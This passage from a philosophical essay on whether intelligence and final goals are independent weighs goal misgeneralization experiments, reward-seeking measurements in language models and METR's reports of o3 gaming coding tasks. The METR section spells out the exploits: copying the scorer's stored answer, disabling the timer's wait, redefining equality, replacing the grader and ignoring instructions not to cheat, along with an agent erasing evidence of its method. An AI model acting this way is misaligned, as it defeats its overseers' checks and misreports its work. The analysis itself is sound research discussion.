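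If lumpenspace is right, the training version fails for systems that face this pressure. The statistical version also fails, as it does in Miller and colleagues' bargaining scenario. The no-extra-difficulty version would also be in doubt, since a paperclip maximizer would face the extra difficulty of keeping its goal. Lumpenspace explicitly concedes the possibility version.

Yudkowsky argues that a system wouldn't deliberately give up its goal. In his example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become something that cared less about paperclips. The argument covers deliberate changes of goal, but not goals that drift by accident or systems that lose to their competitors.

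In a competition, even a small inefficiency could matter. If two systems started out equal and one grew 1 percent faster in each period, it would be about 21,000 times as large as the other after 1,000 periods. But lumpenspace doesn't estimate how many resources it would take to keep track of what a paperclip is, and a system that valued intelligence for its own sake would have inefficiencies too. It might spend resources on getting better at things it never needed to do, like the curious machine with its useless puzzles. A paperclip maximizer would acquire more intelligence only when it expected the benefit to exceed the resources used, so it isn't obvious which system would win.

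Competition might not favour intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that swarms of small, fast-copying programs might defeat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people to control the world, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

Lumpenspace thinks the best objection is that a system with a pointless goal might need to win only once. If it became powerful enough early on, it could prevent rivals from arising and so escape the competition. Lumpenspace answers that the system would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. That is a good reason to expect the winner to stay intelligent, but a much weaker reason to expect its goal to change, because it could do all of these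 things in order to go on making paperclips.

The essay also lists evidence that would count against its view, such as self-modifying systems that protect the goals they started with, or agents with rigid, narrow targets that regularly beat agents that optimize for intelligence. Another example would be increasingly capable models that keep to their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes greatly. A capable model that games its tests would be a good example of this only if scoring well on tests had become the model's own goal.

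## Whether a gaming system has a goal at all

The independence claim is about final goals, so a system that games its objective can be an example of it only if the system has a final goal. It isn't obvious that the circling boat had one. It may have wanted reward itself, or it may have wanted to hit the targets, which happened to give points. It may also have wanted nothing and just repeated turns that training had reinforced. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in the lagoon, because the turns hit the targets and the targets gave the reward.

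They predict different things if someone changes the game after training has finished.

| Change to the game | If it wants reward | If it wants to hit targets | If it repeats reinforced turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targets move to another part of the course | It goes to the targets | It goes to the targets | It circles the empty lagoon |
| The targets stay but give no points | It stops hitting them and looks for points elsewhere | It keeps hitting them | It keeps circling |

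The policy has to stop learning before the test. Otherwise the new scores would change it, and the boat might find the moved targets by trial and error whichever description was true. With the second change, a policy that saw only the screen couldn't tell that the targets had stopped giving reward unless the screen showed the score, so a boat that wanted reward might keep hitting them.

Clark and Amodei didn't report either test. The boat's well-timed passes suggest that the policy was responding to its surroundings, but a boat that turns at a constant rate can also arrive on time if the targets reappear at regular intervals.

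### What counts as a goal

On the modest account that Dung takes from Dennett, a system has whatever goal best helps us predict its behaviour across many situations. For example, we can understand some of a chess program's moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Dung adds that the patterns behind such predictions are really there in the behaviour, so attributing a goal is more than a choice of words. On this account, the table above helps us find out what the boat's goal was. If the boat had kept circling an empty lagoon, it would have had hardly any goal.

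Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned a similar idea into a calculation, following earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They compare two explanations of a path τ that a system takes through its environment. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it is a device following some fixed rule d. The probability of the path under each explanation is

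p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules,

where η says how plausible each reward function or rule was beforehand. If the first probability is larger, the system counts as pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues tried this method on paths through a small grid. One simulated policy reliably headed for the square where the goal used to be, and the calculated probability that it was an agent was more than 99.9 percent. For another, which had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was about 7 percent. They acknowledge that the method is impractical in large environments, but it suggests why the boat is hard to classify. The simple rule "keep turning left" predicts a circle well, so the calculation might class the boat as a device until somebody moved the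 targets.

On a stricter account, a system has a goal only if it internally represents an outcome and uses that representation to choose between plans. Millidge's design with a separate planner and reward function would qualify. A policy that maps situations directly to actions might not, even if it behaved identically. There is good reason to use the stricter account here, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes means-ends reasoning, which requires representing ends.

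### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally seek reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, but Turner pointed out that this describes the purpose of the training, and that the resulting policy may pursue something else.

The argument depends on how training works in the methods Turner had in mind. The training program runs the policy, records what it did, and makes the actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. The reward is an input to the training program, so the policy doesn't need to represent it.

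Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time. The network was probably recognizing rubbish and reaching for it, so those habits grow stronger. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But its training has never reinforced thoughts about the button, and it may also foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish lying around, which a robot that cares about rubbish would not want. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill uses the same reasoning.

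Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red things as much as agents that go to the goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, even if that policy involves pressing the reward button, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

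Turner limited the argument to certain training methods and excluded AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, mentions that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. The questioner asked for proofs or experiments to settle which algorithms those are. Planners that predict the reward of each plan and pick the plan with the highest seem to be at least one clear case, because predicted reward guides their choices.

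Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default. He originally assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce, but language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins. He also insists that writing the expected test answers into code is an unintended solution and doesn't by itself show that a model cares about the reward signal.

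This is a problem for Dung's second premise, that the reward function determines a reinforcement learning system's goal. If Turner is right, the premise can fail even on Dung's modest account of goals.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of such a failure is from 2021 and uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied widely, so the agent couldn't memorize a route and had to learn to run and jump.

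The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still made its way competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time. A crude program that just moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50 percent of the time by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may arise because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

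The boat scored very well on a reward function that left out what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent's reward function was correct and the agent still scored badly, so a faulty reward can't explain its failure. The training levels can partly explain it, because the coin was always at the end. CoinRun is also a specification failure under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition of a task specification.

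CoinRun also bears more directly on independence than the boat does. The boat's skill and its supposed goal are hard to tell apart because the score measures both. In CoinRun, the agent could still get through levels skillfully even when it turned out not to be heading for the coin. Langosco and colleagues could also change the goal without changing the reward. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result: agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. So with the same reward function and learning algorithm, small changes to the levels produced competent agents with different goals. This is fairly good evidence for the training version of the independence claim, though only in one simple game.

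But "move right" is such a simple goal that a critic could call it a habit. In another of the experiments, which gives better evidence of a goal, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it had to collect keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen. The keys were in different places each time, so the agent can't have been repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Collecting keys had been a means to opening chests and had become something like an end in itself, which is how Ngo expects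 agents to come to want resources and power.

On the strict account, it is doubtful that even these agents have goals. Like many such systems, the CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic is the nearest thing the agent had to a representation of what was good. Its estimates were high at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But the critic's estimates weren't guiding the agent's movements. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

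Armstrong and colleagues also tested a system that kept both interpretations of its training open. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end, from the same kind of training levels and some unrewarded experience of the new ones. A person then chose between them by picking one of two pictures. After more practice with the chosen reward function, the system got the coin 71.70 percent of the time. In this case, the designers' specification was missing only a single choice between two alternatives.

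### Whether language models seek their graders' approval

CoinRun agents did not represent the source of their reward. Language models can, and recent work has tried to find out whether this affects their behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition deliberately excludes systems like the boat that collect reward without representing where it comes from.

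Their method resembles moving the boat's targets, except that they move the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If R is how often a copy writes the first style, the gap is

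R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one with a fixed habit. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish its coding task without breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9 percent of the time when they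 said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents. So the model became much more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, without becoming more dishonest after learning that it rewarded finishing the task. This counts against the idea that the model simply wanted to finish tasks, or had a fixed habit of breaking promises, since it gave up both when it thought the grader would prefer honesty.

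On questions of coding style, the late checkpoints also sided with the grader more than the early ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those three conflicted with each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little over training. The researchers found a similar effect in models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat. In another model, Kimi K2.5, learning to cheat raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

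This is the best evidence so far that a broadly capable model can pursue its grader's approval, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it struggled with the model trained to please users. They also had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed.

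Models' written reasoning also provides evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during the same training run, even on tasks where its reasoning didn't get longer. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify records, such reasoning appeared in 54.9 percent of samples from the model at the end of capability training and 2.7 percent from the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In ordinary use, such reasoning appeared in about 0.03 percent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

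Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that found a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from this representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation affects what the model does. It is less clear whether the model uses the representation to compare plans, as the strict account requires.

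### Reflexes, and approval as a means

Some people who use these models don't see them as reward-seekers. nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Claude Opus sometimes makes its work sound more successful than it is. Users can easily get it to agree that this is unwelcome, but find it almost impossible to make it stop. If the model were trying to please the user, or even a gullible judge, it should change its behaviour on learning that they disliked it. But the behaviour persists, much as the boat would keep circling after the targets had gone.

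A researcher who worked on both OpenAI studies replied that models demonstrably adapt to what they think the grader wants. nostalgebraist already accepted this, citing Højmark and colleagues, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the behaviour carries over from graded tasks to ordinary use. Another reader doubted that the distinction was sharp, because brains are also built out of reflexes and more varied training would make a model's reflexes more sophisticated. That seems right, and on the modest account the result can still be called a goal, because a reflex that adjusts to enough different circumstances is a goal in Dennett's sense.

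Even a model that flexibly pursues approval may not want it for its own sake. It might expect approval to stop its developers from changing it, and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish the two cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists several sets of motives that would produce nearly the same behaviour in training. A model might want high reward on its current task, or it might want developers to choose it for deployment, with or without reward. It might be scheming, which here means seeking influence to achieve something else later. Or it might have a jumble of narrower motives that together produce similar behaviour. Approval is a final goal in only some of these cases.

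### What each account leaves of the independence claim

If the modest account is right, the agent that collected keys had a goal, and so did the CoinRun agent and the boat, though this is a little less certain. The training version then has real support in narrow systems, but Dung's second premise needs amending. The whole course of a system's training, including where the designers happened to put the coin, determines its goal. This makes goals harder for designers to choose, but no less variable. The o3 results fit the training version less well. Training aimed only at capability also made the model more responsive to its grader, as we would expect if Garfinkel is right that capability and goals usually develop together.

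If the strict account is right, the boat probably had no final goal, and its behaviour is evidence neither for nor against independence. The same is probably true of the CoinRun agent. This doesn't affect the possibility version, which rests instead on arguments like Armstrong's about AIXI and oracles, in which the agents have explicit goals by construction. The training version has to rely on language models, which contain a representation of the grader, but nobody has shown that the grader's approval is a final goal for them.

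The statistical version gets no help from either account, since researchers are still arguing about what a single model wants.

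## Whether understanding what was meant stops the gaming

The boat had no concept of a race, so nobody could expect it to recognize that circling the lagoon wasn't what its designers intended. Today's language models can usually identify what a user meant. Many critics of the more alarming stories about AI thought this kind of understanding would solve the problem, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would notice that its literal objective wasn't what anyone wanted and would correct it.

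### The case that a clever machine would know better

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a popular version of this argument in a 2018 Popular Science article, *We're told to fear robots*. He considers stories in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. He thinks these stories are self-refuting because they depend on designers who could build an all-powerful machine but would give it control of the world without testing it, and on a machine that could rewire brains but would make elementary mistakes about what people mean. Pinker argues that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals. He thinks it also includes working out a speaker's intentions from context, so a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

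Earlier in the same article, Pinker accepts a claim very close to the independence claim. He writes that being smart "is not the same as wanting something", so a superintelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, a machine could be brilliant at working out what a speaker meant without wanting to do it. Pinker can reply that developers test their products and would get rid of a robot that ran red lights. This is a reasonable argument that designers can leave a lot unsaid and check whether the machine has filled it in correctly, which counts against the specification-difficulty claim but not against any version of the independence claim.

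Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, tries to show that the dopamine story contains a contradiction. He assumes only that the machine knows its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts fit the world loosely, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut searches short. He doesn't assume that it shares human values. Its programmers then tell it that the dopamine plan conflicts with what they intended, and that a design error is the likely cause. If it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that such conclusions are often wrong. Loosemore calls the assumption that a machine would do this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expects that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to consider more of the context.

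This argument works well if the machine has made a mistake by its own standards. Suppose its goal is for people to be happy in the ordinary sense, and it has wrongly concluded that dopamine drips would achieve this. The programmers' protest is then good evidence against the plan, and a sensible machine would drop it. But suppose that, because of a programming error, its goal is to get as much dopamine as possible into as many brains as possible. It can agree that this goal came from an error, and that its programmers are horrified, without finding any flaw in the plan. Loosemore says the story makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care", which he considers incoherent in something so intelligent. That answer would be incoherent in a machine trying to do what its programmers meant, but the argument hasn't shown that this machine would be trying to do that.

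Loosemore also suggests adding code that checks the machine's plans against its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had thought this a good idea, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. That is a fair point if consulting people first is a strict rule rather than one more quantity to maximize, though the designers would still have to write that rule correctly.

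In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) discusses Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is given the objective of restoring carbon dioxide to its old level and does so by getting rid of people. She rejects the example's assumption that anyone could insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. She argues that the machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence as it lived within human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgement would restrain how it pursued them, and she thinks general intelligence can't exist without these. She adds that human emotions and apparent biases may also be part of what makes people generally intelligent.

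If Mitchell is right, the training version of the independence claim is false, for much the reason Garfinkel gave. She admits she can't prove her view. Her evidence is that the parts of human intelligence are interconnected, but humans are a single example, and they faced no evolutionary pressure for those parts to be separable.

### Reflecting on a goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) give a more careful version in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examine an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence like ours, but more of it. The second premise holds for instrumental intelligence,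 which is the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal without questioning the goal.

They describe general intelligence as including the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing if something more important comes up. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

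Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't seem to expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. A present-day Go program has none of these thoughts, because it knows nothing beyond the board, and it threatens nobody. A program that could think about its electricity supply would seem able to consider whether winning at Go was worth such measures. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could think about the first but not the second.

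They argue against the possibility version, but only for general intelligence. They accept Bostrom's thesis if intelligence means skill at means-ends reasoning, as he defined it. They also accept that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed it badly, so they aren't dismissing specification gaming.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. If, as he suggests, learning develops this capacity together with the capacity to respond to evidence, developers couldn't easily remove it from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of the system.

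This is plausible for at least part of what an intelligent agent has to learn. A machine that negotiates contracts needs to notice when the other party is frightened, has misunderstood the terms or is keeping a promise to their own disadvantage. These facts are morally relevant, and they also help the machine predict what the other party will do. But a good con artist notices the same things and uses them to cheat people. So the argument gives more reason to expect that an intelligent agent will notice morally relevant facts than that it will respond to them well.

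Railton's suggestion is about which goals will normally come with high intelligence, so it challenges the training and statistical versions. It doesn't challenge the possibility version, because he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. An abstract of a later lecture, the University of Oxford's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics (Lecture 3)*, treats it as an open question how far the methods that taught machines to play games and translate languages could also teach them to recognise moral issues and cooperate.

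### Knowing a goal and having it

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summed up the standard reply by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care. His core argument, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is that programmers give an early, fairly simple machine a goal when neither they nor it can say exactly what people value. The machine later becomes intelligent enough to understand what they meant, perhaps better than they do, but the original goal still guides it.

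The programmers might try to get round this by telling the early machine to replace its goal with a better one once it understands human values. Bensinger answers that they have to code this instruction too, and the early machine doesn't yet know what a better goal would be. They would have to give it some rough test for recognizing one, and any mistake in the test would affect what the machine became.

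Dung applies the same distinction to the philosophers. The independence claim separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could also reconsider that goal, as Müller and Cannon say, but like Gandhi in Yudkowsky's example, it would normally have no motive to change it.

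One objection is that people reconsider their deepest goals and sometimes change them. Dung answers first that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. But then caring about justice, or about one's own children, would be a means to eating and breathing, which is hard to believe. His second answer is that AI systems differ from people because training gives them their goals by a process separate from their reasoning. This answer is stronger, but it depends on his claim about reinforcement learning, which CoinRun and the language model experiments have already complicated.

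Some philosophers think that moral knowledge motivates by itself. According to a strong form of this view, called moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are also objective moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, it seems to follow that it would be motivated to act morally. Both internalism and objective moral truths have support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 percent did so for internalism. If the same people answered both questions, at least 6 percent favoured both.

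But as Dung explains, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what the judgement will cause. Imagine a machine that says killing is wrong, gives excellent reasons, and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist could accept that such a machine is possible and deny only that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

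Both sides cite psychopaths. Railton points to evidence that they have cognitive deficits, which suggests that moral and general learning are connected. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible examples of people who understand morality well but are unmoved by it. Both could be right if the deficits are real but mild. The connection would then be too weak to prevent an intelligent person from being a psychopath, and there is no obvious reason why it should be stronger in a machine.

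The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he doubts that it would often change the goal as a result. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard keeping its present goal nearly always wins. The exceptions are special cases such as threats and bargains. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine promises a mountain of paperclips in return for a change of goal.

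He gives a similar answer to the list of Go thoughts. Being able to consider a thought is different from coming to believe it. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing this. It can also consider the idea that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the idea is false, and a very intelligent machine won't believe it. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can see that the idea is true without being motivated by it, because it cares about Go, not suffering.

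Häggström admits that this reasoning would fail if there were an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. He calls this combination of claims the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it, but gives it some probability. If it held, no such agent could keep paperclips as its final goal for long, and his replies would be circular because they assume that one could.

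His replies also assume a machine with one final goal that settles every comparison. Most people who value honesty, money and their family have no single standard for ranking them, and thinking about how they conflict can change how much each one counts. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than higher intelligence. Perhaps it is, but a machine with a similar mixture of motives could still revise them by reflecting, much as Müller and Cannon describe. So the disagreement depends partly on whether training will give machines a single fixed goal. Even if it doesn't, the result of a machine's reflection would depend on the motives it started with.

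### What GPT-4 changed

Bensinger assumed in his argument that a machine would acquire its goal before it could understand people well. Language models seem to have reversed the order. When OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it could already answer most everyday moral questions sensibly and follow the intended meaning of instructions. Matthew Barnett asked in an essay whether Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares should now accept that giving machines good goals is easier than they had said.

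Barnett separates three tasks that people often run together:

1. The machine has to understand what people value.
2. Its designers need an explicit way to find out how good any outcome is, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. This is the value identification problem.
3. The machine has to care about bringing good outcomes about.

Barnett agrees that nobody at MIRI expected a superintelligence to fail at understanding. But he argues that they had presented both value identification and making the machine care as hard. For example, in a 2017 talk Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares blamed the flood first on everything that Mickey's objective left out. Barnett thinks GPT-4 goes a long way towards solving value identification, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good.

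Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and wrote in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes mattered because designers would have to get all of it into those preferences. Soares similarly said that a machine could always have learned about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett answered that they were rebutting something he hadn't said.

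One commenter put the disagreement more clearly, in a way Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. If human values are complicated, designers are unlikely to hit on them by chance and have to convey a great deal of information. But now a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good might be enough. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the designer has to supply far fewer bits because the model has already learned the rest from human writing.

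A reply, apparently by Bensinger, pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others objected that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making it. That seems right, but the more serious difficulty is that a machine optimized for the model's approval would be optimizing a proxy. The model's judgments may match people's on ordinary outcomes but be wrong about some strange one, which a powerful optimizer would be good at finding. The language model that steered every story towards a wedding was exploiting a judge of this kind.

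Barnett has a good argument that language models make goals much easier to write down, which weakens one part of the specification-difficulty claim. MIRI's reply relies on the independence claim that a machine can understand all this and still want something else. These two positions are compatible. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to become so good with language so early. Developers can now train goals into a system that already knows what "friendly" means, so his argument about the early machine no longer applies in its original form. The remaining worry is that training might not make the system care about being friendly.

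Some commenters doubted that anyone could tell whether GPT-4 cares about what people want. One asked what evidence could show that it only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought present models do care, and the difficulty is making powerful ones care robustly. Those models would need to have no conflicting concerns, apply their care correctly in new situations, and keep it when optimizing much harder. This seems a better way to think about language models than asking whether they care.

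A year later Barnett restated his main point as one about behaviour. He recalled that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to follow its assigned goal rigidly and literally, with disastrous results, and said that language models instead usually do what their users mean. This version is easier to test, because it would be weakened if models often did things they knew their users plainly didn't mean.

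### What o3 did, and what it said about it

METR found cases of this in a 2025 study that ran recent models as agents on software development and AI research tasks. METR had tried the tasks on people and other AI agents beforehand to make sure that the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult. On the larger of the two task sets, a second model flagged suspicious runs for METR's staff to read. Most of their examples come from OpenAI's o3.

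In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time. On another task, o3 redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. On a third, it replaced the program that judged its work with one that always reported success.

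After o3 had produced its plan for the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its exploit was what the user intended.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each wording. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game most runs. In another version, METR presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, and o3 gamed 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. METR also suspects that o3 detected that the scenario was contrived, so it might behave differently if the stakes seemed real.

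METR paid people more for higher scores on the same tasks, yet knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

A small follow-up, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, adapted one of METR's tasks and several others, and also found that o3 often gamed them when told not to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two incidents from the study that are similar to o3's behavior. An Anthropic agent gamed its task after the programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds.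 An OpenAI model was told to use particular software but didn't, and inserted code that erased the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

The two incidents show that this behaviour didn't end with o3, but not how common it is, since there is no count of the runs in which it didn't occur. The erased evidence matters because a model that hides how it got its answer has probably represented, in some form, that somebody would object.

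Pinker could say that METR's staff caught o3 by testing it, as he expected developers to do. But his claim that interpreting intentions is part of intelligence doesn't help his case, because o3 could interpret the intention and went against it. The results are a bigger problem for Loosemore. He expected the danger only from rigid, logic-based machines, not from systems more like neural networks, which weigh many weak considerations at once. Language models are neural networks, and o3 came close to giving the answer he thought incoherent.

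They are also awkward for Müller and Cannon. To find the scorer's stored answer, o3 had to look beyond the problem it had been set, which is a small example of stepping outside the frame. It could also recognize that its plan wasn't what the user wanted, but it didn't act on that. A defender can fairly reply that o3 was no superintelligence, and that a one-word answer isn't reflection. Cheating on a test is also only a minor moral matter, so the results don't refute Railton's suggestion about fully developed intelligence. Still, this kind of observation favoured independence in the earlier calculation with invented probabilities, and the boat example couldn't provide it.

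### Whether the knowledge was active at the time

o3 gave the ten answers after it had written its plan, when asked directly. It may have written the plan without considering what the user wanted, then judged it correctly, as it would have judged anyone else's. Similarly, someone may write an angry email without thinking about fairness, then see that it was unfair when a friend asks. Ten answers about a single plan are also not much evidence about other plans.

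The program is some evidence of what o3 knew when writing it. In the opening comment, o3 describes the program as a solution for the scorer and explains that it will run the real computation outside the scoring system. So o3 distinguished between being scored and being used, and knew what the real work would be. That is close to knowing that the shortcut wasn't the point of the task, though it doesn't show that o3 considered whether the user would mind.

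OpenAI also helped METR check the private reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. It ran METR's classifier on 2,752 earlier queries and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. In the suspicious cases, o3 had reasoned about its exploits in much the same way as it described them in its answers, so the exploits were deliberate. But METR doesn't report that this reasoning mentioned the user's wishes.

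The added instructions are stronger evidence. When the prompt includes an instruction not to cheat, the model has the relevant information before it acts, and o3 mostly gamed the task anyway. It might not have classed its plan as cheating. METR points out that a model could see such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That would also explain why o3 sometimes said its exploits were what the user intended.

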